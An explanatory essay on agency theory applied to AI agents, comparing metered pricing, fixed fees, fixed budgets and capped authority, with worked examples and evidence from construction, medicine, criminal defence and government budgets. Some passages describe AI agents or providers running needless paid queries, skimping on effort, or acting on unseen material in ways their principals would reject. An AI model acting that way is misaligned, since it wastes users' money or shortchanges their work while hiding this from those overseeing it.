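# Fixed fees, fixed budgets and capped authority for AI agents acting on someone's behalf

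## The four arrangements and what an agent can gain from each

Agency theory is the branch of economics that deals with an agent acting for a principal, the person or organisation that bears the results. Employees, lawyers, brokers and building contractors are all agents in this sense. In *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), one of the first formal treatments of the relationship, Ross wrote that examples of it are universal. The theory exists because an agent usually has interests of its own and the principal sees only part of what the agent does.

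The same theory now applies to software. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Given tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment account, it can carry out a long job for a user, with a cost at every step. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, pass on stories from colleagues about research budgets that vanished at an alarming rate, and about a single student who by accident used up the token allowance of an entire course. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, and most firms that sell access to models charge by it.)

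Someone who delegates work to a person or a program can pay for each action the agent chooses to take, pay one fee for the whole job, hand over a fixed budget, or limit what the agent may decide. A self-interested agent would gain something different from each arrangement.

### Hidden action, hidden information and surplus

*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) divides the principal's difficulties into hidden action and hidden information. Under hidden action, the agent does something that the principal cannot observe, and the outcome depends partly on that action and partly on chance. If the outcome depended on the action alone, the principal could infer the action from the outcome. Arrow's standard example is the physician. A patient who recovers slowly cannot tell whether the doctor took too little trouble or the illness was stubborn. Under hidden information, the agent has observed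 something that the principal has not, so the principal may see the action and still not know whether it was right. The patient knows that the doctor ordered a scan but not whether the symptoms called for it.

*Agency Theory*, a review of the field by Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025), places hidden information before the contract (whether the agent is any good) and hidden action after it (whether the agent is working). Arrow's definition of hidden information is broader and includes whatever the agent learns on the job, and an agent that searches databases is constantly learning. The two problems also occur together. *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, by Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), studies a buyer whose seller has a private production cost and makes an effort that nobody can verify. It finds that the best contract always combines features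 that appear separately when only one of the problems is present.

The loss when an agent serves its own interests can be measured against the surplus, which is the value of the work to the principal minus the cost of doing it. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, defines surplus the same way for a regulated firm, as consumers' valuation less production costs. The surplus does not include the agent's payment. If the work is worth v, costs c and earns the agent a payment t, the agent gains t − c and the principal gains v − t, so together they gain v − c, whatever t is. The payment rule still matters to the surplus because it influences what the agent does. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) describes the surplus as a pie, with the contract influencing its size through the agent's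 choice of action and also determining how the two parties divide it.

An agency rent is what the agent gains beyond the least it would have accepted, because the principal cannot see its costs or actions. If a contractor would have taken a job for $12 but gets $20 because the client doesn't know what materials cost, the contractor collects a rent of $8. The rent affects how value is divided, but no value is wasted. Waste is a separate matter. Jensen and Meckling, in the 1976 analysis that Zhang and Papagiannidis summarise, counted three agency costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on "bonding" (giving assurances of good conduct), and the residual loss from the agent's decisions still differing from those the principal would have made. An agent can cause a large residual loss while gaining little or nothing itself.

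### Three questions that separate the arrangements

Under per-action discretion, the agent decides on each action separately, the principal pays the costs as they arise, and no overall limit applies across the actions. AI services that work this way usually charge a price per token. This is a form of metered payment, which rises with the amount of work or computation the seller reports. Under a fixed fee, the agent receives one payment for the whole job, covers its own costs from it and keeps the rest. A fixed budget is also one sum for the whole job, but it remains the principal's money. The agent spends it on the principal's behalf, and anything unspent returns to the principal or lapses. Capped authority limits which actions the agent may take, or how large each may be, and leaves the agent free to choose within the limit.

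Fixed fees and fixed budgets are easy to confuse because both set a known sum for the whole job. The four arrangements differ in who keeps any unspent money, who pays for each additional action, and which actions the agent may take.

| Arrangement | Who keeps what is unspent | Who pays for one more action | Which actions the agent may take | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action discretion | Nobody, as there is no sum set in advance | The principal | Any | Too many actions |
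| Fixed fee | The agent | The agent | Any that pass as doing the job | Too little work, or poor work |
| Fixed budget | The principal, or nobody if the money lapses | The principal, until the money runs out | Any that the budget can cover | Spending up to the limit on things of little worth |
| Capped authority | Nobody, as there is no sum set in advance | The principal | Only those within the limit | Many permitted actions that add up to a large loss |

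Actual contracts mix these arrangements. The seller of a monthly chatbot subscription receives a fixed fee, and the usage limit that often comes with the subscription works like a token budget that expires at the end of the period.

### The same job under each arrangement

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out which suppliers can deliver a rare machine part. The agent searches a commercial database that charges $3 a query. The first query is worth $10 to the user, because it turns up the most obvious suppliers. The second is worth $8, the third $6, the fourth $4 and the fifth $2. Later queries turn up nothing new.

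| Queries run | Value of the last query | Total value | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $3 | $7 |
| 2 | $8 | $18 | $6 | $12 |
| 3 | $6 | $24 | $9 | $15 |
| 4 | $4 | $28 | $12 | $16 |
| 5 | $2 | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| 6 | $0 | $30 | $18 | $12 |
| 10 | $0 | $30 | $30 | $0 |

Four queries are best, because the fourth is worth $4 and costs $3, while the fifth also costs $3 but is worth only $2. The agent reads the results as they come in, so it knows roughly when further queries are yielding less. The user sees only the final answer and perhaps a bill.

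The first arrangement is per-action discretion. Suppose the agent is a provider, meaning the firm that runs an AI model and charges for its work. The provider charges $4 a query and pays the database $3, so it earns $1 on every query, including the tenth, which is worth nothing to the user. If it runs ten queries, it takes in $40, pays the database $30 and keeps $10. The user has paid $40 for results worth $30 and is $10 worse off than with no search. Nothing in the arrangement stops the provider from running more. At twenty queries, its profit is $20 and the user's loss is $50. Lowering the price to $3 removes the profit but doesn't give the provider a reason to stop. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences likewise says that the seller has no incentive to economise under a cost-plus contract, in which the buyer reimburses the whole of any cost overrun.

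Per-action discretion differs from a rule under which the principal approves each action. Fama and Jensen (1983) argued that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial risk survive partly by separating those who initiate and carry out decisions from those who ratify and monitor them. A user who had to approve each query at $4, and knew what each was worth, would stop after the fourth. The provider would then earn $4 and the user $12, restoring the full surplus of $16. But a user who has not read the results cannot tell that the fifth query is worth less than the second, so approval replaces hidden action with hidden information. Approval also takes time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent's authority as a set of dials, where wider rights to act save the principal the work of review but raise the residual loss, because more actions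 can go wrong.

Suppose the user instead pays $20 for the whole job. Each extra query costs the provider $3 and brings in no more revenue, so the provider gains by running as few as it can get away with. If it runs one, it keeps $17. The user has paid $20 for $10 worth of results, the same $10 loss as with the ten metered queries, although there is now a surplus of $7 where before there was none. Dütting and colleagues open their survey with a human version of this problem, in which a website owner pays a freelance designer a lump sum and cannot tell how much effort went into the design.

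The fee works far better if the user can verify that the provider ran four queries. If the user pays $20 for four and nothing for fewer, the provider earns $8 by running four and loses $3 by running one. With four queries, the user receives $28 worth of results for $20, so each side gains $8. Ross noted that a fee that depends directly on the act can always force the agent to perform a particular act, so he saw the difficulty as monitoring what the agent does. How much of the provider's $8 counts as a rent depends on what the user knows about the provider's costs.

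A fixed fee makes the provider the residual claimant, the party who keeps whatever is left after paying the costs. According to the Academy's paper, this leads to efficient work without checking only if the agent is risk-neutral and is the residual claimant to the surplus itself. Under the $20 fee, the provider keeps only what is left of the fee, while the user gets the value of the answer. To hand over the whole surplus, the user would have to sell the job. The provider would pay $8 up front, own results worth $28, spend $12 on four queries and finish $8 ahead. It would choose to run four queries without being checked. However, results are seldom worth as much to the provider as to the user. Dütting and colleagues also exclude payments from agent to principal, a standard assumption they call limited liability, partly to rule out trivial but unrealistic solutions.

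With a fixed budget of $18, the user pays for each query and gets back whatever is unspent. The agent neither gains by saving nor loses by spending, so how much it spends depends on what else it cares about. An agent that wants only what the user wants stops at four queries and returns $6. One that likes to be thorough, or fears blame for missing a supplier, spends all $18 on six queries, and the surplus falls from $16 to $12. The extra $6 is slack, which is the part of a budget that exceeds what the job needed and that the agent uses for its own ends. The user can lose no more than $18.

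A budget that is too small also does harm. Six dollars buys two queries and leaves a surplus of $12, the same as the budget that was too large. The example understates the harm because each query keeps its value even if no other follows, whereas many jobs are worth little half done. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report complaints from users of AI services who hit their usage limits midway and found that incomplete responses had used a large part of their tokens.

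A $3 cap on each query keeps the agent out of a premium database that charges, say, $9 a query, but it does not limit the number of queries. Ten queries at $3 each comply with the cap and wipe out the surplus, and a hundred would cost $300 for the same $30 of value. Adding a limit of four queries makes the two caps together equivalent to a $12 budget. That is the ideal budget here, but only a user who already knew the right number of queries could have set it. Caps are most useful when an action's price does not reflect the harm it can do. A command that erases supplier records may cost $3 or nothing, so a fee or budget would not prevent it, but a rule that the agent may only read the database would.

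### Provider and model

In AI services, "agent" can mean the provider or the model, and each arrangement affects the two differently. The provider is a business that wants to make a profit. It sets the price, chooses which model answers a request, and decides how much computation the model uses by default. The model does the work, picks the next query, and stops when its training or instructions lead it to. It has no bank account, and any aims it has come from training.

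Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen assume that AI agents maximise payment minus cost, and they concede that this assumption rests partly on conflating agents with their providers. They argue that a for-profit company is likely to design the same trade-off into its agents, or that the agents absorb it in training, and that language models have shown they can understand and react to economic incentives. As preliminary evidence they cite Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, which had got worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes: the model now set its own thinking time, and a new effort setting was at a middle level by default. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret the saving in computation as profit for the provider. That is a plausible account of the firm's motive, although a firm might also cut thinking time because customers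 dislike waiting. The episode is weak evidence about the model, because people at the company chose the default and nothing in the episode suggests that the model responded to what anyone earned.

Research on AI contracts covers both kinds of agent. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) discusses economic studies of a provider that can secretly substitute cheaper computation for a better model, along with experiments that place language models themselves in economic conflicts. In one of these experiments, an online shopping task by Phelps and Ranson, the model faces principals with competing objectives. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the agent is closer to a provider. Its contract gives it a share of the value it produces, and it chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend. The language model is an input, much like the database queries above.

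A principal therefore has to ask whether an arrangement can affect the provider, the model or both. A flat $20 fee gives the provider a reason to route the job to a cheaper model or to make the model stop early. The fee doesn't change the model's own choices unless the provider has trained or instructed the model to respond to it. A budget written into the model's instructions works only to the extent that training has taught the model to follow it. A cap enforced by the database's own software binds both the provider and the model.

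A model with no money motive can still act against its principal's wishes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives three reasons this can happen when the agent is a program. No principal can fully specify an objective. The agent also reads material the principal never sees, such as a vendor's page, and may act on information the principal would have rejected. And the principal sees outcomes but not the actions and reasoning that produced them. A model could run ten queries because its instructions asked for a thorough search, and people dispute whether that counts as a rent.

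Although an operator can record everything a program does, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that language models plausibly hold task-relevant information in internal representations that nobody can see or interpret directly, and that even seeing those internal states would not let a principal reliably infer the agent's intent. A full log of the supplier search would show how many queries the model ran, but the user would still have to judge whether the seventh was a reasonable way to spend $3, given what the first six had found.

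## Fixed fees, where the agent keeps what it does not spend

In the supplier search, the provider could save money only by running fewer queries, so the $20 fee led it to run too few. Most jobs also offer ways to save money without making the result worse for the principal. A builder can shop around for timber, plan the work so that nobody stands idle, and take care not to break things. All of this takes effort, and how much effort the builder makes depends on who keeps the savings.

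### How much the agent saves

Let the cost of a job be θ − e, in thousands of dollars. Here θ (theta) is what the job would cost if the agent made no effort to economise, and e is the amount its effort saves. The effort costs the agent e²/2 in trouble. The first dollar of savings takes almost no trouble, and each further dollar takes more than the one before, until at e = 1 saving another dollar takes a dollar's worth of trouble. The principal pays a lump sum F and also reimburses a share s of the cost. The agent is left with

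F − (1 − s)(θ − e) − e²/2.

When the agent raises e slightly, it keeps 1 − s of each extra dollar saved and takes on e in extra trouble per dollar, so it stops at e = 1 − s. It therefore chooses e = 1 under a fixed fee, where s is 0, and e = 0 under full reimbursement, where s is 1. This choice does not depend on θ, so a builder on a difficult site saves as many dollars as a builder on an easy one.

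| Share of cost reimbursed | Cost saved | Agent's trouble | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed fee) | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 1/4 | $750 | $281 | $469 |
| 1/2 | $500 | $125 | $375 |
| 3/4 | $250 | $31 | $219 |
| 1 (full reimbursement) | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The fixed fee produces at least as large a net saving as any other payment rule in the table, and the principal does not have to monitor the agent to get it. But moving slightly away from the fixed fee loses little of that saving. An agent that bears half of its costs still delivers three quarters of the best net saving.

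### What the principal pays for it

The calculation doesn't settle how high the fee should be, and the principal is at a disadvantage in setting it if only the agent knows what the job will cost. Leaving effort aside, suppose a job is worth 1 (again $1,000) to the principal and its cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the principal offers a fee k, the agent accepts when its cost is below k, which happens with probability k, and the principal then gains 1 − k. The principal's average gain is k(1 − k), which is highest at k = 1/2.

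The job is worth doing at any cost below 1, and the average cost is 0.5, so the possible surplus is 0.5. At k = 1/2, the principal gets 0.25. The agent accepts half the time, at an average cost of 0.25, so its rent is 0.25 when it accepts and 0.125 overall. The remaining 0.125 is lost because the agent refuses jobs that would cost it more than the fee.

| Fee | Principal's gain | Agent's rent | Lost on refused jobs |
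|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $187.50 | $31.25 | $281.25 |
| $500 | $250 | $125 | $125 |
| $750 | $187.50 | $281.25 | $31.25 |
| $1,000 | $0 | $500 | $0 |

If a job is worth $1,000 to the principal and the fee is $500, an agent whose cost is $100 keeps $400 as rent, while an agent whose cost is $600 turns the job down. Raising the fee to $600 would get that job done, but the principal would then pay an extra $100 to every agent that would have accepted $500. Only a fee of $1,000 gets every job done, and the agent then takes the whole surplus.

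If the principal could see the cost afterwards and reimburse it, the principal would keep the whole 0.5. That works because the cost is fixed in this example. If the agent can influence the cost, reimbursement removes its reason to economise, so the principal has to trade off savings against the rent the agent keeps.

### Laffont and Tirole's menu

Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, worked out the best way to make this trade. In their model a government buys a public good from a firm. The government sees what production cost, but it sees neither θ nor e, while the firm's manager knows θ from the start. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains the solution, the manager announces an expected cost, and the announcement determines the contract:

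payment = A(ĉ) + s(ĉ) × (c − ĉ).

Here ĉ is the announced cost, c is the actual cost, A(ĉ) is a lump sum and s(ĉ) is the share of any overrun that the government pays. A firm that announces the lowest possible cost gets a pure fixed fee (s = 0). For firms that announce higher costs, the government pays part of any overrun, so they make less effort to cut costs. The government sets the terms so that each firm does best by announcing its true expected cost.

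A small example shows why a buyer would weaken some firms' incentive to save. Suppose a buyer must have a job done, and the builder's θ is equally likely to be 2 or 2.5. A single fixed fee has to be $2,000, because the high-cost builder still spends $1,500 after saving $1,000, and needs another $500 to make up for the effort of saving. The low-cost builder can do the job for $500 less and keeps the difference as rent. Full reimbursement leaves no rent, but neither type of builder saves anything, so the buyer pays $2,250 on average.

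The buyer can instead let the builder choose between a flat $1,750 and a cost-sharing contract. The cost-sharing contract pays $2,125 for an expected cost of $2,000, plus half of any overrun or minus half of any saving. The high-cost builder would lose $250 on the flat fee, so it takes the cost-sharing contract, saves $500 and breaks even. The low-cost builder gains $250 either way, so adding a dollar to the flat fee would make it choose that contract. Ignoring that dollar, the buyer pays $1,937.50 on average, less than under either single contract. The high-cost builder now cuts costs too little, which wastes $125, but the low-cost builder's rent has fallen by $250.

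So a regulated firm's costs can be higher than necessary even when the regulation is well designed, as the Academy points out. In the original model, the government dislikes rent because it has to raise the money through taxes that distort the economy, while a private buyer simply doesn't want to pay it.

The full menu is complicated, and designing it requires knowing how likely each level of cost is, but a much simpler version does fairly well. The Academy cites a 2003 result by Rogerson, in which the firm chooses between one fixed-price contract and one that reimburses all costs. If the manager's utility is quadratic and all cost types are equally likely, this pair captures at least three quarters of the surplus that the full menu would generate. Gagnepain and Ivaldi, who estimated a model of French public transport in 2002, concluded that offering operators such a choice would raise welfare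 significantly. *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility* (Evans, 2010) shows that what the agent could earn elsewhere can determine whether a menu of linear contracts achieves the best result.

Evidence from American telephone regulation roughly fits the theory. The Academy reports that companies under price caps, which let a firm keep what it saves, charged lower rates on average and reported higher profits than companies whose prices followed their costs. But efficient firms have more reason to argue for a price cap, so some of the difference may arise because the firms under caps were already more efficient.

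The menu also depends on the buyer paying what it promised. If a firm invests and its costs fall, the buyer may be tempted to cut the payment, and a firm that expects this may not invest. The firm must also be unable to inflate its accounts, since Laffont and Tirole assume that the buyer sees the true cost of production.

### Savings on quality nobody can check

So far the builder has saved money only through effort. Suppose it can also use cheaper materials behind the plaster, where the client will never look. Let q be the amount this saves, and let the trouble of hiding it cost the builder q²/2. The builder has the same incentive to make either kind of saving, so it chooses q = 1 − s here too.

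If each dollar of hidden savings reduces quality by a dollar, the fixed fee loses its advantage. The builder saves $1,000 through effort and $1,000 through cheaper materials, but his trouble is worth $1,000 and the client loses $1,000 in quality. These losses cancel the $2,000 saved, so the net gain is zero, the same as under full reimbursement, where the builder does neither. Reimbursing half the cost is the best rule, with a net gain of $250. If each dollar of hidden savings reduces quality by $2, full reimbursement is best, even though the builder then makes no effort to economise.

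This is the main objection to fixed fees, and Laffont and Tirole reached a similar conclusion in their later work. The Academy's summary distinguishes goods that buyers can inspect before purchase from goods whose quality they discover only afterward. When buyers can inspect the good, sales reveal its quality, so a regulator can reward the firm for the volume it sells and still give it a strong reason to cut costs. When they can't, and the manager cares mostly about present income, the same payment rule has to encourage both quality and cost-cutting, so a regulator that cares a great deal about quality should reimburse more of the firm's costs.

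The simplest remedy is to write a verifiable standard into the contract, like the four queries in the supplier search. However, this only protects the parts of the work that are checked. If an inspector tests the wiring but not the insulation, the builder has a reason to save on insulation. Fixed prices for AI services have the same problem whenever a user cannot tell how much work went into an answer.

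Reputation can protect quality that no contract covers, provided clients eventually find out what they bought and the agent needs their future business. Online labour markets try to create these conditions with ratings. Dütting and colleagues give reasons to doubt that ratings work well, citing Aruguete and colleagues (2019) on careless online work and Garg and Johari (2021) on ratings so inflated that they carry little information.

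The principal can also pay by result. Dütting and colleagues cite several studies in which this significantly affected the quality of work. A website owner, for example, could pay a designer according to the increase in visitors. This gives the designer a reason to do useful things that the owner could never have specified or checked. However, the designer's pay also depends on luck, since visitors may stay away for reasons unrelated to the design, and the owner needs a measure that tracks what they value.

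### Jobs that change along the way

Even with perfect quality checks, a fixed fee can be a poor choice for a complex job. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, start from practice in private construction, where plans often turn out to be incomplete. The buyer can pay for a more thorough design up front, or leave gaps and renegotiate when they appear. Under a fixed fee, the builder has agreed to build only what the plans describe, so the two sides have to renegotiate the price for every change. Under cost reimbursement, the buyer can order the change and pay what it costs.

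Suppose that renegotiating a change under a fixed fee would use up $2,000 in delay and haggling, while under reimbursement the parties could agree on changes at no cost. Given the $500 net saving from the first table, the fixed fee is then worth having only if the chance of a change is below one in four. The buyer can lower that chance by paying for better plans, which is cheap for a garden wall and very expensive for a hospital. Bajari and Tadelis conclude that buyers do better with cost reimbursement as projects become more complex. In their 1999 working paper, they reach the same conclusion for projects where the buyer values early completion more.

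In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agent knows its costs and the principal doesn't, so the agent profits from its private information. But in a complex construction job, neither side may know what the work will require. A menu of contracts that gets the builder to reveal its private information can't reveal what the builder doesn't yet know.

Buyers may pay for renegotiation before it happens, through higher bids. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2004) estimated the costs of renegotiating highway repair contracts and found that they significantly affected contractors' bids. A low initial fixed price is therefore a poor guide to the final cost of a job whose plans will change.

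### Doctors paid per service or per patient

Health systems pay many doctors either a fee for each service or a fixed sum for each patient (capitation). Comparing real practices is difficult because doctors may choose the scheme that suits them and because patients differ between practices. In *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011) avoided both problems by running a laboratory experiment with 42 medical students in Bonn. They randomly assigned 20 students to earn a fee per service and 22 to earn a fixed sum per patient.

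Each student made 15 decisions, choosing between 0 and 10 services for a patient described on a screen, which also showed the student's profit and the patient's benefit for every possible choice. The best number of services for the patient was 3, 5 or 7, with an average of 5 across patients. Services cost the students the same under both schemes. The patients were imaginary, but the experimenters sent the money value of their benefits, about €274 in total, to a charity that treats eye disease. This was enough for nine cataract operations.

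| Services the patient needed | Average given, fee per service | Average given, fixed sum per patient | Benefit lost, fee per service | Benefit lost, fixed sum per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.96 | 3.11 | 15% | 7% |
| 5 | 6.68 | 4.55 | 9% | 15% |
| 7 | 7.16 | 5.54 | 6% | 17% |
| All patients | 6.60 | 4.40 | 10% | 13% |

The students gave a third fewer services when paid a fixed sum than when paid per service. Patients who needed little care did better under the fixed sum, and those who needed more tended to do better under payment per service, although only the difference for patients needing 3 services was statistically significant. Paying per service cost the payer 16 percent more.

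Self-interest alone would have produced far worse treatment. A student on the fixed sum earned most by providing no services, yet the average was 4.40 services. Only 8 percent of all choices maximised the student's profit, and six of the 42 students always chose what was best for the patient. The stakes were low, at about €7 a student, and Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues draw only qualitative conclusions for real clinics.

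The field studies they review have mixed results. In a 1992 randomised trial by Davidson and colleagues, American doctors paid high fees per service saw patients more often than doctors paid a fixed amount per patient (capitation). Hutchinson and colleagues, however, found no difference in hospital use between the two schemes in Ontario. In Britain, Croxson and colleagues studied a scheme that gave general practices their own fund, based on past spending. Doctors increased their hospital activity before joining to get a larger fund, then reduced it after joining to keep the surplus.

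The students in the experiment also had to treat every patient, so they could not profit from a fixed fee by choosing whom to treat. Some economists warn that doctors on capitation may do this by picking healthy patients. Like the agent that refused jobs in the earlier example, an agent paid the same fee for every case benefits from taking the cheap cases and leaving the expensive ones.

### Defence lawyers moved to flat fees

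The stakes are much higher in criminal defence. American governments must provide a lawyer for any defendant who cannot afford one, and they often hire private lawyers to do this. *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) examines a pilot programme in North Carolina. In 2017 the state required six counties to replace the hourly rate with a flat fee for each completed case. It based the fees on average hours for each type of case, so that expected pay stayed about the same. Lee compared the change in outcomes in those counties with the change in counties that kept the hourly rate.

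Convictions rose by 4.7 percentage points, or 11 percent, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. The chance of incarceration rose by 4.6 points, or 37 percent. Lawyers reported 11 percent fewer hours, completed cases 25 percent sooner, and were 36 percent more likely to finish a case on the day they first met the defendant.

The reported hours are the weakest part of this evidence because a lawyer on an hourly rate has a reason to exaggerate them and a lawyer on a flat fee has little reason to record them carefully. The speed of cases and the court results don't have this problem. With only six treated counties, the results could also be due to chance, so Lee repeated the estimate for randomly chosen groups of six counties and found that the main results held up.

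Lee found no significant change in which lawyers did the work, although some with a steady supply of private cases became less willing to take appointed ones. This suggests that the same lawyers put in less effort. Agan, Freedman and Owens (2021), in *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*, found a similar pattern in Texas, where appointed lawyers get worse results than privately hired ones. Differences between the cases explain much of the gap, but so does the same lawyer doing worse when appointed than when hired. Weaker lawyers being more likely to take appointed work explains less of it.

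A similar reform in South Carolina had a different outcome. In November 2012 the state switched the private lawyers it uses when public defenders have a conflict of interest from an hourly rate to $900 a case. Schwall (2017), in *A Study of How Different Incentive Systems Can Impact Criminal Defense*, found that reported hours fell by 48 percent. Lawyers also went to court less often and spent about 30 percent less time there when they did. Court time is harder to inflate than other hours because judges and clerks can see it. Yet Schwall found no statistically significant change in guilty outcomes, charge reductions or sentence lengths.

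Lawyers' effort fell in both states, but harm to defendants appeared only in North Carolina. Reputation may be part of the reason. In Schwall's model, the prospect of future cases can offset the effect of a flat fee if getting those cases depends on effort in the present one. North Carolina appointed lawyers in rotation, which would weaken that link. Many of the extra hours under South Carolina's old rate may also have done little for defendants, or the study may have been unable to detect a moderate harm.

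States cannot easily solve the problem by paying for acquittals because, as Lee notes, most have adopted an American Bar Association rule that forbids fees contingent on the outcome of a criminal case. An hourly rate does not always help either. *The Problematic Structure of Indigent Defense Delivery* describes appointed lawyers whose hourly pay stops at a low maximum for each case. After that, extra hours earn nothing, just as under a flat fee. The article also criticises governments that award flat-fee contracts to the lowest bidder, who may have the lowest costs or may simply plan to do very little work.

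Even if South Carolina's defendants were no worse off, the state did not save money. Its $900 fee was about $100 more than the average payment per case under the hourly rate, so the lawyers received more money for fewer hours.

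## Fixed budgets, where unspent money is not the agent's

Suppose South Carolina gave its appointed lawyers a $900 budget per case for investigators and expert witnesses, instead of a $900 fee. Skipping a witness would no longer add to a lawyer's income, so lawyers would have less reason to skimp on what a case needs, but also less reason to avoid unnecessary spending.

Alabama's old rules on jail food show why it matters who keeps unspent money. *Use It or Lose It* (Khalil, Kim and Lawarree, 2019) recounts from newspaper reports that the law let sheriffs personally keep any money they did not spend on prisoners' meals. Two sheriffs bought a truckload of sausages at a bargain price and fed prisoners corn dogs at every meal for about three months. Another bought a $740,000 beach house with leftover food money. The law turned what was nominally a food budget into a fixed fee, and prisoners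 got worse food as a result.

### Slack as a fee paid in kind

A manager who may not pocket unspent money can still spend it on a nicer office, travel or extra staff. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (Antle and Eppen, 1985) models a manager who knows how much a project needs, while headquarters does not, and who spends any excess on such perks, or "slack". If perks are worth as much to the manager as cash, the budget works like a fixed fee paid in kind, and headquarters faces the same trade-off between rent and refused jobs as the principal who set a fee for a $1,000 job. Antle and Eppen thus explain why a firm turns down some profitable projects while giving others more money than they need.

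However, perks are usually worth less to the agent than they cost, so a budget can lose the principal a lot of money even when the agent gains very little. Siemroth (2023), in *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*, mentions a $9,000 chair that the Pentagon bought at the end of a fiscal year, when a $5,000 chair would presumably have done as well. If the official who sits in it would have paid $500 for the extra comfort, the other $3,500 of the $4,000 difference is wasted. Under a fixed fee, the agent would have kept the whole $4,000 as rent.

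### The best budget for an agent that spends everything

When unspent money lapses, an agent will spend up to the limit if spending brings even a slight benefit, as the agent with the $18 budget did when it ran six queries.

Suppose a job's true need is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $100. Only the agent learns the need, and it always spends the whole budget B, meeting the need first and wasting the rest. The need falls below B with probability B/100, and the average waste in those cases is B/2, so

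expected waste = (B/100) × (B/2) = B²/200.

The need exceeds B with probability (100 − B)/100, and when it does, the average shortfall is (100 − B)/2, so the expected shortfall is (100 − B)²/200. Suppose also that a dollar of shortfall hurts the principal three times as much as a dollar of waste.

| Budget | Expected waste | Expected shortfall | Total loss (waste plus 3 × shortfall) |
|---|---|---|---|
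| $25 | $3.13 | $28.13 | $87.50 |
| $50 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $50.00 |
| $75 | $28.13 | $3.13 | $37.50 |
| $90 | $40.50 | $0.50 | $42.00 |
| $100 | $50.00 | $0 | $50.00 |

The best budget is $75. At a budget of B dollars, one more dollar goes to waste with probability B/100 and meets a need with probability (100 − B)/100. A dollar of unmet need counts three times as much as a wasted dollar, so the two balance when B = 3(100 − B). The principal still leaves some need unmet in a quarter of cases, because the largest needs are rare and the last few dollars set aside for them would be wasted nearly every time.

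Siemroth also finds that deliberately underfunding the agent can be the best policy when money is costly to the principal and checking the agent's spending is even more costly.

### Year-end spending in the US government

Most US federal agencies have budgets that expire on 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that federal contract spending from 2004 to 2009 was 4.9 times as high in the last week of the fiscal year as the weekly average for the rest of the year. That week accounted for about 9 percent of the year's contract spending, compared with the 2 percent expected if spending were even.

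A year-end surge in spending does not prove waste, because an agency that cannot foresee its needs has good reason to hold money back early in the year. Siemroth cites work by Hurley and colleagues (2014) in which a planner who wants only the best value for money does this. Stronger evidence comes from Liebman and Mahoney, who found that the government gave substantially lower quality ratings to its large information-technology projects when they began at year-end. These ratings cover only one kind of purchase, and a low rating could mean that officials chose a project nobody needed or that they bought a useful one in a hurry, though either would be a harm caused by the deadline.

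In a 2007 survey of Defense Department staff responsible for spending, which Siemroth cites, 95 percent of respondents said that year-end spending had an efficiency problem. On average, they estimated that 32 percent of it went on low-priority items or was at least partly wasted. *Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats* (Khalil, Kim and Lawarrée, 2013) reports that the department's inspector general examined 75 year-end purchases from 2004 and found hasty planning or improper funding in 74 of them. The auditors had selected those purchases, so the figure does not show how common such problems were across the department. The auditors also found that the department had moved $2 billion of unspent money into a special technology account, apparently to hide it from Congress and spend it later.

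One agency, the Department of Justice, can legally do something similar by carrying unused money forward for information-technology purchases. Liebman and Mahoney found that its technology spending rose far less at year-end than that of other agencies. This fits the theory, though one department may differ from the others for many reasons. Liebman and Mahoney also used a model of agencies' spending to calculate that letting agencies carry money forward could raise welfare by up to 13 percent.

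Letting agencies roll over unspent money may do less to reduce year-end spending when procrastination is the cause. Baumann (2019), whose work Siemroth reviews, found that spending by British agencies also surges at year-end, partly because they procrastinate. An agency that puts off decisions until the deadline may put them off longer if the deadline moves.

### Returning money or rolling it over

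If the agent in the $0 to $100 example returned whatever the job did not need, the principal could grant $100, meet every need and get $50 back on average, with no loss. But the agent gains nothing by returning money.

The principal could pay the agent a bonus for returning unspent money. Suppose a wasted dollar is worth 20 cents to the agent. A bonus of 25 cents per returned dollar would then make returning it the better choice. The bonus would cost the principal $12.50 on average, compared with a loss of $37.50 under the best budget without a bonus. In 2017, members of the US Congress from both parties backed a bill to pay bonuses to public employees who identify and return unused funds. But such a bonus is also a small fixed fee, so an agent that values meeting a dollar of real need at less than 25 cents would return that dollar too.

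Letting an agent roll over unspent money rewards saving with more money for the job. Siemroth's model has two years, each with its own budget and an unpredictable need. The agent places a high value on spending that meets needs and a lower, but still positive, value on spending beyond them. Unused money expires unless the principal lets the agent carry some of it into the second year.

Suppose the budget is $75 a year, needs are again equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the first year's need is $20. If the budget expires, the agent wastes the remaining $55. If the agent can roll over every dollar, it saves $25, which raises the second year's budget to $100, enough to cover any need, and it wastes the other $30.

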